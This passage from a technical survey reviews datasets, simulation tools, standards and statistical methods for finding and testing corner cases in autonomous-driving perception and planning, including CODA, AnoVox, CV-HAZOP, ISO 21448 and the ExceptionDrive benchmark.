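In 2021, Bogdoll and colleagues proposed *corner case descriptions*, machine-readable records of a case's level, type and participants. They intended these descriptions to extend existing languages for traffic scenarios. OpenSCENARIO, for example, already describes what each road user does and in what order, and OpenDRIVE describes the road. A corner case description would add the case's category and the details that matter for it.

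They sketched a record for a photograph of a street in blinding winter sun:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | Physical |
| Type | Global outlier |
| Scene | Winter |
| Sun | Low, over the road |
| Visibility | Poor |
| Vehicle 1 | In the other lane, coming towards the car |
| Vulnerable road user 1 | Pedestrian on the road ahead, moving from left to right |

The level comes from the 2021 extension of the taxonomy and the type from the 2020 original. The record has no numbers, so a simulator would still need the pedestrian's distance and speed. Leaving the numbers out is also useful because one record can then produce many variants, such as with the pedestrian 10 or 40 metres ahead, or with the sun slightly higher.

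In another example, three successive images show a pedestrian crossing the road, disappearing behind a turning car and coming back into view. The pedestrian stays in the record for the middle image, but the entry "visible" changes to false. A description of that image alone would leave the pedestrian out.

Bogdoll and colleagues suggest using such records to filter datasets and check them for gaps. A fleet car could also start recording whenever its surroundings match a description.

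Triggering a recording is difficult when the object is unknown. One of the proposal's sketches describes a person in a costume beside the road, with the entry "clothing: costumed". A network that could fill in this entry would already recognise costumes, so the person would hardly be an unknown object. The car would have to react to a less specific signal, such as a high anomaly score, and somebody would have to complete the record afterwards. The proposal was purely conceptual and left automatic description as an open research question.

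### From an ontology to a running simulation

A year later, in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, Bogdoll and colleagues built a working system for simulated data based on an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things, their properties and the relations between them. For example, an ontology can define fog as a kind of weather and a cyclist as a road user with a position, and both can belong to the same scenario. Software can use these definitions and relations, which a plain list of corner cases lacks, to find every scenario with a cyclist or to place a cyclist in fog.

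The master ontology has 100 classes, such as vehicle, action and corner case level, and 683 statements that connect its parts. Creating a simulation of a car driving into fog takes four steps.

1. A scenario designer writes a short script, using ready-made functions that add cars, weather and events.
2. A generator turns the script into an ontology for this one scenario. It has 94 individual items. The master ontology supplies 67 of them as defaults, including a standard car with cameras, and the other 27 are new.
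3. A converter writes the result as an OpenSCENARIO file, which divides a story into acts, manoeuvres, events and finally single actions. Each event waits for a trigger. The fog's trigger is that the car has travelled a certain distance.
4. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs the file, and the fog appears when the car has gone that far.

The team built ten scenarios this way, eight basic ones and two combinations.

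| Level | Basic scenarios |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixel |
| Domain | Sudden dense fog |
| Object | A vending machine falls onto the road |
| Scene | Traffic signs fall onto the road; a crowd of runners fills it |
| Scenario | A cyclist manoeuvres oddly in the oncoming lane; a car cuts in closely; a pedestrian runs in front of the car |

The eight scenarios cover every type in the standard taxonomy except the global outlier, such as glare. The software created the two combinations by merging existing scenarios, such as the runners and the cyclist. Nobody had to write the combined scenarios from scratch, which is the clearest advantage over a list.

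People still did most of the creative work. The team took ideas from the literature, dashcam videos and brainstorming sessions, and a designer then had to script each basic scenario and choose its corner case level. Camera faults such as dead pixels needed separate scripts, started by hand. Technical problems kept the team from importing new 3D objects, so every object, including the "unknown" vending machine, came from CARLA's own library.

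The team showed that a designer can simulate corner cases at every level of the taxonomy. They didn't train or test a network, so they didn't show that the resulting images improve perception.

### Searching recordings that already exist

An ontology can also help find corner cases in existing data. In *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline*, Tülleners, Moers and colleagues (2023) started with an Excel sheet in which experts noted corner cases and their causes. A script transferred the entries to an ontology, and the team then described by hand what a matching scene must contain. They defined a traffic jam as at least ten vehicles driving in the same direction as the recording car while that car is moving slowly. This definition includes a threshold, which the original definition of a collective anomaly lacks.

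Another script turned these descriptions into searches of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. This first required matching the ontology's terms to the dataset's labels. For example, if the ontology separates food trucks from post vans but the dataset has only "truck", both have to map to "truck".

In the last step, the team ran a detection network on the dataset and counted an object selected by the search as a confirmed corner case only if the network missed it. Developers could then see which entries on the experts' list still cause errors in a particular network, and repeat the check after retraining.

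The search finds only what annotators have labelled, and it excludes the scenario level because the ontology describes single moments. Each description took manual work, so the trial covered only seven cases. One of them, excessive lidar reflections in rain, was a poor match for the chosen network, which uses only camera and radar and so can't miss a car because of lidar reflections.

### CODA: unusual objects from real traffic

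*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects object-level corner cases from three existing datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China. It has 1,500 images with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers and traffic cones. Each object had to block the car's potential path or be about to do so. It also had to belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual example of a common one. More than 90% of the objects belong to uncommon classes, and cones, barriers and similar traffic equipment make up the majority.

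The largest source, ONCE, has a million scenes, too many to inspect by hand, so the team filtered it automatically.

1. An algorithm removes the ground from the lidar data and groups the remaining points into objects.
2. A segmentation network labels the camera image. The filter discards objects that mostly overlap with background classes such as road, building or vegetation.
3. A detector looks for common road users, and the filter discards whatever it recognises.

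About 10% of the scenes remained. People checked these and kept 1,057, roughly one in a thousand of the original million.

The filter saves a lot of labour, but it can discard some of the worst cases. The second step may remove a crate that the segmentation network confidently labels "road" or a fallen tree that it labels "vegetation", and the third may remove a bear that the detector classifies as a pedestrian. Annotators added missed objects to the scenes they kept, but they never saw the other 90% of scenes. On the German images, which the team had selected without the filter, the filter found 64% of the large corner cases and 40% of the medium-sized ones, even with a generous matching rule.

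Li and colleagues then tested standard detectors. They measured average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how well its box must fit. The best detector reached 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on the dataset it was trained for. The stricter requirements lower the average, and at the loosest one the same detector found 23.2% of the objects. The filter had also removed many objects that a detector could recognise, leaving a harder selection, so 12.8% should not be read as the share of unusual objects that detectors find in traffic. On the ONCE images alone, the best detector's average recall was 10.2%.

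In *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) created CODA-LM by adding text to 9,768 of the almost 10,000 images in a later version of CODA. The text describes the important objects in each image, explains why they affect the car and suggests how to drive. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, generated the drafts, and people checked and corrected them.

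The team also fine-tuned a smaller open model on CODA-LM. On 500 test images, it scored 77.7 out of 100 for explaining a marked unusual object, while GPT-4V scored 56.3. GPT-4V scored higher for describing whole scenes (57.5 to 55.0) and giving driving advice (63.3 to 58.1), but it had drafted the reference answers for both tasks, which may have helped it. Much stronger models have since replaced both models, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems.

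### AnoVox: anomalies that are new by construction

When training data come from real recordings, nobody can be certain that a supposedly unknown object is absent from them. A dog, for example, may appear unlabelled in the background of an image. In *AnoVox*, Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by simulating both the normal and the abnormal data in CARLA. They defined normality as what the training data contain (the car and its sensors, the towns and weather, and the other road users and their behaviour) and anything else as an anomaly.

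AnoVox has 245,600 frames from 1,228 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The anomalies include 178 objects, among them 33 animals and 53 household items. The software places these objects near the centre of a lane on the recording car's route. At first, they caused traffic jams, so the recording car often couldn't reach them. The team therefore rerouted the other vehicles and gave them separate labels, since the rerouting slightly changed how they drove.

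Only one anomaly, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, unfolds over time. To keep it out of the training data, the team removed drives in which other vehicles slowed sharply. They added no further types because each takes a lot of engineering work.

The team tested two detectors after training them on 2,975 normal frames. RbA, a camera method that did well on the benchmarks in the previous section, scored an AUROC of 57.3%, little better than guessing. REAL, which uses lidar, scored 43.3%. RbA marked only parts of a cow's outline, and REAL assigned the cow the same uncertainty as the ground.

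Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which divides space into half-metre cubes and makes anomalies much rarer relative to normal data. Scores on the original sensor data were higher. But AnoVox also prevents detectors from relying on differences in image style, because the same simulator draws the cow and the street. This could make it a fairer test of novelty than pasted objects or images from another camera, although it can't show how a detector would handle a real cow.

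*AD4AD* (2026) compares detection methods on 1,850 frames from AnoVox, which it describes as the largest dataset for anomaly detection in autonomous driving.

### Labelling the conditions

For the domain and pixel levels, labeling existing images may be enough. *BDD100K* (2018), a large collection of driving videos, came with tags for six kinds of weather, six kinds of scene and three times of day. *Additional BDD100K Context Annotations* (Heidecker, 2023) provides more detailed labels for about 80,000 BDD100K images. Its 11 attributes cover weather and light (such as precipitation and the time of day), surroundings (such as tunnels and construction sites) and conditions that can affect the picture itself (such as a dirty windshield or reflections).

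The project labelled the whole set rather than selecting corner cases, so that developers can look for conditions with too few images. Heidecker, Susetzky and colleagues (2023), in *Context Information for Corner Case Detection in Highly Automated Driving*, found little or no data for some rare combinations. This is unsurprising because even if each attribute had only two values, there would be 2,048 combinations, or about 39 images for each if they were spread evenly, and common conditions take up most of the images. The team suggests training separate networks to recognise the conditions, which could search unlabelled recordings for the missing combinations.

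### Where the data run out

Most public data on unusual cases concern single images. Of the 23 datasets that Bogdoll and colleagues compare in *AnoVox*, 19 contain only unusual content, three contain only unusual events, and only AnoVox itself contains both.

| Level or type | Main sources | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | BDD100K labels for the windshield, light and reflections; artificial faults | Plentiful if artificial faults are acceptable |
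| Domain | BDD100K labels for weather and lighting; simulated weather | Plentiful for common conditions, scarce for rare combinations |
| Object | CODA and AnoVox | Plentiful compared with the levels above it |
| Scene | Two scenarios from the 2022 ontology; jams found by searching | Almost none with their own labels |
| Scenario: risky, novel | One scenario each from the 2022 ontology | Almost none |
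| Scenario: anomalous | Simulated crashes; sudden braking in AnoVox | Many frames, but few kinds of event |

Corner case data is scarce partly because labels are scarce. Ordinary recordings probably contain many cyclists being overtaken, but nobody can retrieve them by category unless someone has marked where each manoeuvre begins and ends. Datasets of anomalies can also have many frames but little variety. One dataset of simulated crashes has 154,400 frames, all from a single class of anomaly.

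### Driving by the network's output

All of these methods start with some idea of what counts as unusual, whereas *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) lets people discover where a network fails. Two drivers sat at separate steering wheels and controlled the same simulated car in CARLA. The first saw only the segmentation mask, which shows the street as coloured shapes. The second saw the normal image and, like a driving instructor, braked or steered when the first was about to do something dangerous. Each intervention ended the run and saved the previous three seconds.

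The team had stopped training the network early, after five passes through the data, so that it would make more mistakes. The instructor had to intervene about once every 3.3 kilometres. Afterwards, the two recorded the reason for each intervention, and one of the options was boredom. They collected 50 cases involving pedestrians, which gave 1,500 frames.

To measure the benefit, they trained three new networks fully, using equal amounts of data. The first training set had an ordinary mix of scenes. In the second, pedestrians took up more of the images. The third contained the 1,500 corner case frames in place of ordinary ones and had about as many pedestrian pixels as the second. The table gives the intersection over union, averaged over five training runs.

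| Training data | Pedestrians, critical scenes | All classes, critical scenes | Pedestrians, ordinary scenes | All classes, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 46.0% | 69.5% | 49.4% | 76.1% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 69.1% | 55.9% | 75.5% |
| Corner cases | 56.8% | 71.7% | 53.8% | 75.2% |

Training the network on corner cases improved pedestrian segmentation in critical scenes by 10.8 percentage points, but training it on more pedestrians improved it by 8.0, so about three quarters of the gain didn't require corner cases. Kowol and colleagues write that the extra pedestrians had no positive effect, which is inconsistent with their own figures. They also write that the corner cases brought a gain of 2.19%, but that number matches the improvement across all classes, not the one for pedestrians.

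The remaining 2.8 points still favour the method, because the control had nearly as many pedestrian pixels. But in ordinary scenes, the network trained on corner cases was 2.1 points worse than the control at segmenting pedestrians. The critical test scenes also came from the same kind of simulated driving as the training cases, so the gain may not carry over to other dangers.

In a second round, the drivers tried all three networks without knowing which was which. They recorded 13 corner cases in 121 kilometres with the network trained on the ordinary mix, 21 in 163 kilometres with the one trained on more pedestrians, and 11 in 153 kilometres with the one trained on the corner cases. The last network had the lowest rate, but the counts are so small that chance could explain the difference.

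Unlike a search from a list, this method needs no definition of "unusual". It can find an ordinary pedestrian whom the network misses because of the background. In Bogdoll's work on lidar, most failures also occurred in seemingly normal situations. An intervention also shows that the error affected the driving, which a high anomaly score doesn't show.

However, a person can compensate for some errors. The first drivers learned to ignore brief false shapes in the mask, but a real driving system might brake for them. The method also takes two people's time, and it doesn't label the cases by level or type. A taxonomy could help afterwards, for example by showing that all 50 cases involved pedestrians and none involved unknown objects.

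### Does choosing data by category help?

A-Eye compares corner cases with both ordinary data and data matched for pedestrians, but it selected the cases using people's interventions rather than a taxonomy. Cases can also be selected using the network's own outputs. In *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024) measured how much a network's classes, boxes and outlines varied over repeated runs, as in the Bayesian methods above. A classifier used this variation to predict which objects the network had labelled or located badly.

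One team divided the training images of NuImages, a street dataset, into four equal parts. They trained a network on the first part, ran it on the second, and added every image with at least one predicted corner case to the training set. They repeated this for the other two parts. The final network used about 11% fewer images (48,400 of 54,600) than a network trained on the full set, and it performed better.

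This is encouraging, but the selection was weak because the system found a corner case in almost every image and kept between 82% and 87% of each new part. Heidecker and colleagues made no comparison with 48,400 randomly chosen images, and they left it to later work to check whether the result is statistically consistent. The method also can't flag an object that the network misses completely, such as the crate labelled "road", because there is no prediction whose uncertainty it could measure.

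The evidence on data chosen by category is more indirect. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model learned to explain unusual objects well, but its training and test images came from the same collection, so it may mainly have become familiar with CODA's many cones and barriers. Li and colleagues gave two methods designed to learn from very few examples one example of each of CODA's 34 classes. The better method reached an average recall of only 6.7%, which suggests that one image per category is far too few.

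One comparison hints that variety helps with objects beyond those added. Five of the six standard detectors that Li and colleagues tested did best on CODA after training on BDD100K, which labels more kinds of object than the other two training datasets. Faster R-CNN, for example, reached an average recall of 10.7% with BDD100K and 6.8% with each of the others. Li and colleagues credit the larger number of classes, but the datasets also differ in their cameras, places and labelling rules, which may explain part of the difference.

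Schmidt and colleagues also object that categories built from examples don't scale. A direct test could at least show whether such categories are worth the effort. It would add the same number of images to one training set in three ways: at random, by the network's uncertainty and by category. The test images would have to include types that the category-based selection left out, because training on images of bears should improve a network's results on bears. No such comparison seems to have been published. The test would also need to count the hours people spend writing descriptions, checking images and labelling them, because random selection needs no descriptions and the time saved could go to labelling more images.

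## What does testing every category show about safety?

Developers can also build a test plan around a taxonomy to gather evidence that a finished version of the software is safe enough, rather than to improve it. Planning a test around the person who steps out from behind a trailer would take four steps.

1. The team chooses the categories that can occur in the car's operational design domain. If the domain excludes snow, a snow test only has to check that the car notices the snow and stops driving itself.
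2. They vary the parameters of each case, such as the car's speed, the light and the distance at which the person appears.
3. They set a pass criterion before running anything.
4. They record the gaps, meaning categories without any test and parameter values that nobody tried.

A sensible pass criterion would require the car to slow down before it reaches the trailer. At 30 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 8.5 metres to stop. If the person appears 6 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time even with perfect detection. At 20 km/h, the same car stops in 4.7 metres. Scores for the camera software don't measure whether the car slows down in advance.

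A single limit for a whole category can also mislead. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests how much image noise a driving model can tolerate in six scenarios. The limit calculated for all six together was stricter than necessary in four of them. Two kinds of disturbance can also cause the same average error in the planned path even though one causes severe failures more often. The paper proposes giving each scenario its own noise limit and its own cap on severe failures.

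### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) is the main standard for hazards that arise even though no component has broken. For example, a camera and its software can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. ISO calls such a weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

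Many corner cases are triggering conditions, but the terms don't match exactly. A railroad crossing with open gates is a corner case in the 2020 taxonomy, but it is a triggering condition only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour. Dead pixels belong to the taxonomy's pixel level, but ISO covers electronic faults in an older standard, ISO 26262, so a team that tests the whole pixel level needs both standards.

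ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. In the standard, "known" means known to the developers, while in the taxonomy it means known from the training data. A bear on the road is a known scenario for any engineer who has read the 2021 list of examples, even if the network has never been trained on one.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises what developers have to do. They specify the system, identify its hazards and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They then search systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and change the design if necessary. For known hazardous scenarios, they test both the parts of the system and the whole system. For unknown ones, the recommended methods include exploring real traffic and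 running a test fleet for a long time. After release, developers have to keep monitoring the cars.

Category tests mostly cover known scenarios, because someone has to describe a case before it can be tested. Varying the parameters can still produce unexpected results. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that generates layouts, runs them in a simulator and flags a layout as unknown and hazardous if the navigation software breaks a safety limit. The layout becomes a known scenario once the developers have recorded it.

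ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adds guidance for components that use machine learning. It covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, testing, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the requirements partly from a definition of the input space, the range of inputs the component has to handle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done so for Level 3 systems.

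Neither standard appears to require a corner case taxonomy. "Corner case" isn't among the 34 terms that ISO 21448 defines, and none of its clause headings mentions a taxonomy. ISO 21448 does require a systematic search for triggering conditions, and Betschinske and colleagues report that it also requires tests with "sufficient coverage" of the relevant scenarios. A taxonomy is one way to organise that search. It could also help with ISO/PAS 8800. For that standard, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning general demands on a dataset into measurable ones, each traceable to a safety requirement. For example, "enough unusual objects" would become a minimum number of images for each category. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, so its requirements may change.

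### How a short list becomes thousands of tests

"Sufficient coverage" could mean one test per category or one test per combination of categories. The second requires far more tests, even if a team picks only a few conditions at each level, including the ordinary one.

| Level | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Clear image, dirty lens, overexposure, dead pixels | 4 |
| Domain | Dry day, rain, fog, snow, night, foreign country | 6 |
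| Object | Familiar objects only, animal, lost cargo, person in costume, unusual vehicle | 5 |
| Scene | Ordinary street, object in an unusual place, crowd, roadworks | 4 |
| Scenario | Following the road, overtaking a cyclist, car cutting in, hidden pedestrian, ignored stop sign, joining a freeway | 6 |

The 25 entries in the list form 4 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 2,880 combinations. Testing each combination at three speeds and three distances would raise the number to 25,920. Some combinations make no sense, such as a crowd on a freeway entrance, but removing half of all the combinations would still leave almost 13,000. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes the same combinatorial explosion as an obstacle to systematic testing.

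The team can't rely on testing each condition separately, because conditions sometimes affect each other. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, light fog made one network's false alarms on lost cargo much more frequent but barely affected another network, so the team can't know in advance which combinations it can skip.

A common compromise is to cover every pair of conditions at least once. The 25 entries form 248 pairs from different levels, and one test covers ten of them. The team would need at least 36 tests, which is manageable, because the domain and scenario levels alone form 6 × 6 pairs. But the same entries form 1,220 combinations of three, and 36 tests can cover at most 360 of those. Koopman's example combines four conditions (an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian), so a plan based on pairs might well miss it.

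### What 300 clean tests prove

Even a plan that covers every combination once would say little about how often the car fails. Suppose the car fails a certain kind of test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of *n* = 300 passes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher *p*. After 300 passes in a row, the team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* passes and no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when *n* is large.

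| Tests passed, none failed | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A car that passes one test could still have a failure rate of 90%. A car that fails one time in ten in every type would have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of passing one test in each of the taxonomy's nine types. A single test is useful mainly when the car fails it, because one failure reveals a problem.

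Testing each of the 2,880 combinations above 300 times would take 864,000 tests. A simulator might be able to run that many, but the calculation also depends on two assumptions that are easy to violate.

The tests must be independent. A camera that takes 20 frames a second records 300 frames in 15 seconds, but those frames show nearly the same street, so they are not 300 independent tests. Rerunning one simulation 300 times with the same settings adds no independent tests either. If a team fixes the software after each failure, it cannot then count a clean run on the same 300 tests, because it has adapted the software to them.

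The tests must also be a random sample of the situations that the claim is about. If a team draws 300 cases of pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, the 1% limit applies only to such cases. It doesn't apply at dusk, to children if the simulator has only adult figures, or to real streets if the simulator's pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the situation occurs. Betschinske and colleagues use ISO's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The system must not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers calculate that limit by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 100 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, the limit is one unintended braking per 500,000 kilometres.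 To show with 95% confidence that the system meets it, a test fleet would have to drive about 1.5 million kilometres without any unintended braking, under the usual statistical model, which again assumes independent events.

Suppose the car passes a confusing road sign once every 1,000 kilometres and brakes for 1% of these signs. That makes one unintended braking per 100,000 kilometres, five times the permitted rate, from this category alone. To meet the target, the failure rate would have to be at most 0.2%, and showing this would take about 1,500 tests without a failure. If the car passed such a sign only once every 100,000 kilometres, even a failure rate of 20% would meet the target.

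A taxonomy doesn't show how often each type of corner case occurs, so the team has to get that from traffic data. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the distance that test fleets have to drive and found none that could fully replace real driving.

### Guide words for finding hazards

The calculations so far start from a given list of categories. *Hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP) is a procedure for producing such a list. It was first used in the early 1970s, for chemical plants. A team picks a part of the plant and one of its parameters, combines the parameter with a guide word such as "too much", and works out the consequences. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of too much flow through a valve.

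Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the procedure to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They traced the light through seven "locations": the light source, the air, single objects, groups of objects, the lens, the camera's electronics and the algorithm. They described these with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "close" and "faster". At least three experts worked on each location, and the analysis took a year.

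One entry starts from the location "object", the parameter "texture" and the guide word "no".

- **Meaning:** The object has no texture.
- **Consequence:** It looks uniform in the image.
- **Hazard:** The algorithm can't find reliable matches.

A blank white wall is a hazard for stereo vision, which estimates distance by finding the same point in the images from two cameras. Every point on the wall looks like its neighbours, so the algorithm may match the wrong points and misjudge the distance.

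The 884 combinations of parameter and guide word produced 947 entries, because some combinations had several meanings. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later work on the checklist, puts the number at more than 1,000.

The method can find hazards that the five-level taxonomy has no obvious place for. Another entry combines the positions of objects with "spatial periodic" to describe the hazard that the algorithm confuses objects in a regular pattern. A row of identical bollards, for example, would be difficult because of how stereo vision works. The bollards are familiar, in their usual place and in normal numbers, so they are not a single-point, contextual or collective anomaly.

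Zendel and colleagues then used the list to check three public test sets for stereo vision. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to the task and searched the images for an example of each.

| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road traffic) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

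Even KITTI, a standard test set for driving, contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Most of those found involved overexposure, underexposure, too little texture or objects hiding each other. All three test sets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the air between camera and object, and the sensor. An algorithm could therefore do very well on these benchmarks without being tested on those effects.

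The team ran six stereo algorithms to check that the hazards are difficult, and compared the errors in the marked areas with those in the whole image. The error rate in the marked areas was higher for every algorithm on every test set, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Boxes of the same size at random positions had roughly the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable because many of the hazards also disturbed the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances.

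The shares in the table measure only whether a hazard occurs. If a hazard was present in a test set, the experts marked it at least once, so a hazard with a single instance counts as covered. By the earlier calculation, passing that one instance would leave the failure rate almost unknown.

### Which errors should count?

Tülleners and colleagues also start from an expert list. Their pipeline, described earlier, tests a detector on the cases in a dataset that match the list. Their trial on the nuScenes validation set shows both what such a search can reveal about a test set and how crude it can be.

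The seven descriptions matched about 32,000 of 122,778 labelled objects, roughly a quarter, although they were supposed to describe rare cases. Rain was the main reason. The dataset mentions rain only in short free-text notes, so the search selected every frame of a rainy drive, and a simple keyword search can also match a note that says "no rain". Two entries, one about lidar reflections and one about radar signals weakened by rain, selected exactly the same data, so a report that listed both as tested would count one test twice.

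The search found no one in a wheelchair. This is probably the most useful result for a test plan, because an average score over the whole dataset would not show this gap.

On average, the detector missed the object in 57% of the selected cases. Tülleners and colleagues expected about 50% anyway because the detector was weak, so this result does not prove that the experts chose difficult cases. Showing that the categories are harder than ordinary traffic would also require the miss rate for the remaining objects.

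Counting misses also treats a distant parked car like a pedestrian directly ahead. In their 2023 study, Breitenstein and colleagues tried to measure which corner cases matter most, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. They changed the intersection over union so that some wrong pixels count more than others:

IoU_w = TP / (TP + Σ w(i) · error(i))

Here TP is the number of correctly labelled pixels, error(i) is 1 if pixel *i* is a false positive or false negative and 0 otherwise, and w(i) is the pixel's weight. Suppose a network labels 470 pixels of a person correctly and makes 530 errors. The ordinary score is 47%. If the person is close and each error has a weight of 1.5, the score drops to 37%.

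The weight combines five criteria. It rises if

- there are many people nearby in the image,
- the network is unsure,
- the predicted class is unusual at that position,
- the car would soon reach the spot, assuming a speed of 50 km/h, or
- the confusion is a costly one.

The costs come from accident research. Labelling a person as road has the highest cost because it could lead to a fatal crash.

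The team applied the measure to the hand-picked Cityscapes images described earlier.

| Type | Ordinary score | Weighted score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 79.5% | 79.0% | −0.5 |
| Physical | 78.3% | 79.1% | +0.8 |
| Domain | 54.1% | 49.0% | −5.1 |
| Object | 80.1% | 80.5% | +0.3 |
| Scene, collective | 78.0% | 75.7% | −2.3 |
| Scene, contextual | 76.2% | 74.9% | −1.3 |

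A lower weighted score means that the errors tended to fall in places that matter for safety. On this measure, domain shifts and collective anomalies were the most relevant types for this network. The result for collective anomalies is partly built in, though, because crowds raise the weights by definition. The sample is also very small, with three images per type. In one object-level image, which shows a dog and a stroller in a crowd, the weighted score was 3.6 points lower than the ordinary one, although the weighted score for the object-level type as a whole was slightly higher.

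Breitenstein and colleagues also simulated a dangerous error by relabelling part of a pedestrian as road. The ordinary score for the altered image was 60.7%, close to the average of 61.5% for single images, so a tester using that score would probably miss the error. The weighted score was 56.0%, but they give no weighted score for the original image, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two scores the relabelled pixels caused. Still, a system could make a dangerous mistake and meet a pass criterion based on the ordinary score. A weighted criterion penalises such mistakes more heavily, but somebody has to justify the weights, as with the relevance-weighted loss discussed earlier.

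### Testing the planned path

Even a perfect segmentation mask doesn't show what the car will do. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore test planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. They argue that a taxonomy of objects isn't enough for this. The same stationary vehicle may require the car to stop if it blocks the lane, give way if it stands in a junction, or drive around it if there is room. A hole in the road and a fallen load look different but may require the same response.

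The benchmark, published in September 2026, has 21 tasks in six families. It pairs real nuScenes scenes with versions of them that have an added hazard.

1. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, checked 850 scenes against the 21 tasks. Of the 17,850 combinations, 3,446 were suitable.
2. An image editor inserted the hazard, such as a collapsed road surface, and left the rest of the scene as unchanged as possible.
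3. A model reviewed the results and kept 3,181 pairs. People inspected 168 of these and accepted 163.
4. The team marked the area on the ground that the car must not enter.

Each planner received both versions with the same navigation command and driving history, so any change in its path should come from the edit. After the edit, the human driver's recorded path may lead straight through the hazard, so it is no longer a valid reference. Luo and colleagues instead measure whether the planned path enters the forbidden area and how much distance it keeps.

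The *unsafe rate* is the share of paths that enter the area. *Clearance compliance* is 0 for a path that enters the area. For any other path, it is the path's distance from the area divided by the required distance, capped at 1. If the required distance is one metre, a path that passes half a metre away scores 0.5. The table's last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average compliance of the paths that stayed out.

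| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Compliance of paths that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 91% |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% |

All seven planners drove into the hazard in more than three quarters of the cases. The oldest planner, ST-P3 from 2022, did best. AutoVLA and OmniDrive had unsafe rates only a few points higher, but when they avoided the hazard, they often passed too close to it.

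A perception score would miss several of these failures. Some planners kept almost the same path as in the original scene, while others reacted in the wrong direction or too weakly. Impromptu VLA would have ranked first in a test that only checked whether the software responded to the hazard, because it changed its path the most, by 2.2 metres on average, but it still entered the forbidden area in 79% of cases.

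The benchmark doesn't show whether a planner failed because it missed the hazard or because it detected the hazard and planned badly, and these failures have different remedies. A perception test on the same pairs could distinguish them. It would also help to know what share of the original paths cross the forbidden areas, since a planner that ignored every hazard would have exactly that unsafe rate.

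In Luo and colleagues' results for four planners, compliance depended less on the family of hazard than on the planner. Across families, Impromptu VLA's compliance ranged from 17.9% to 20.3% and ST-P3's from 17.5% to 24.8%, while DrivoR's never exceeded 8.3%. Some families are also small. Conflicts with signals and traffic rules make up 3.6% of the benchmark, or about 115 pairs, because few scenes have a suitable junction.

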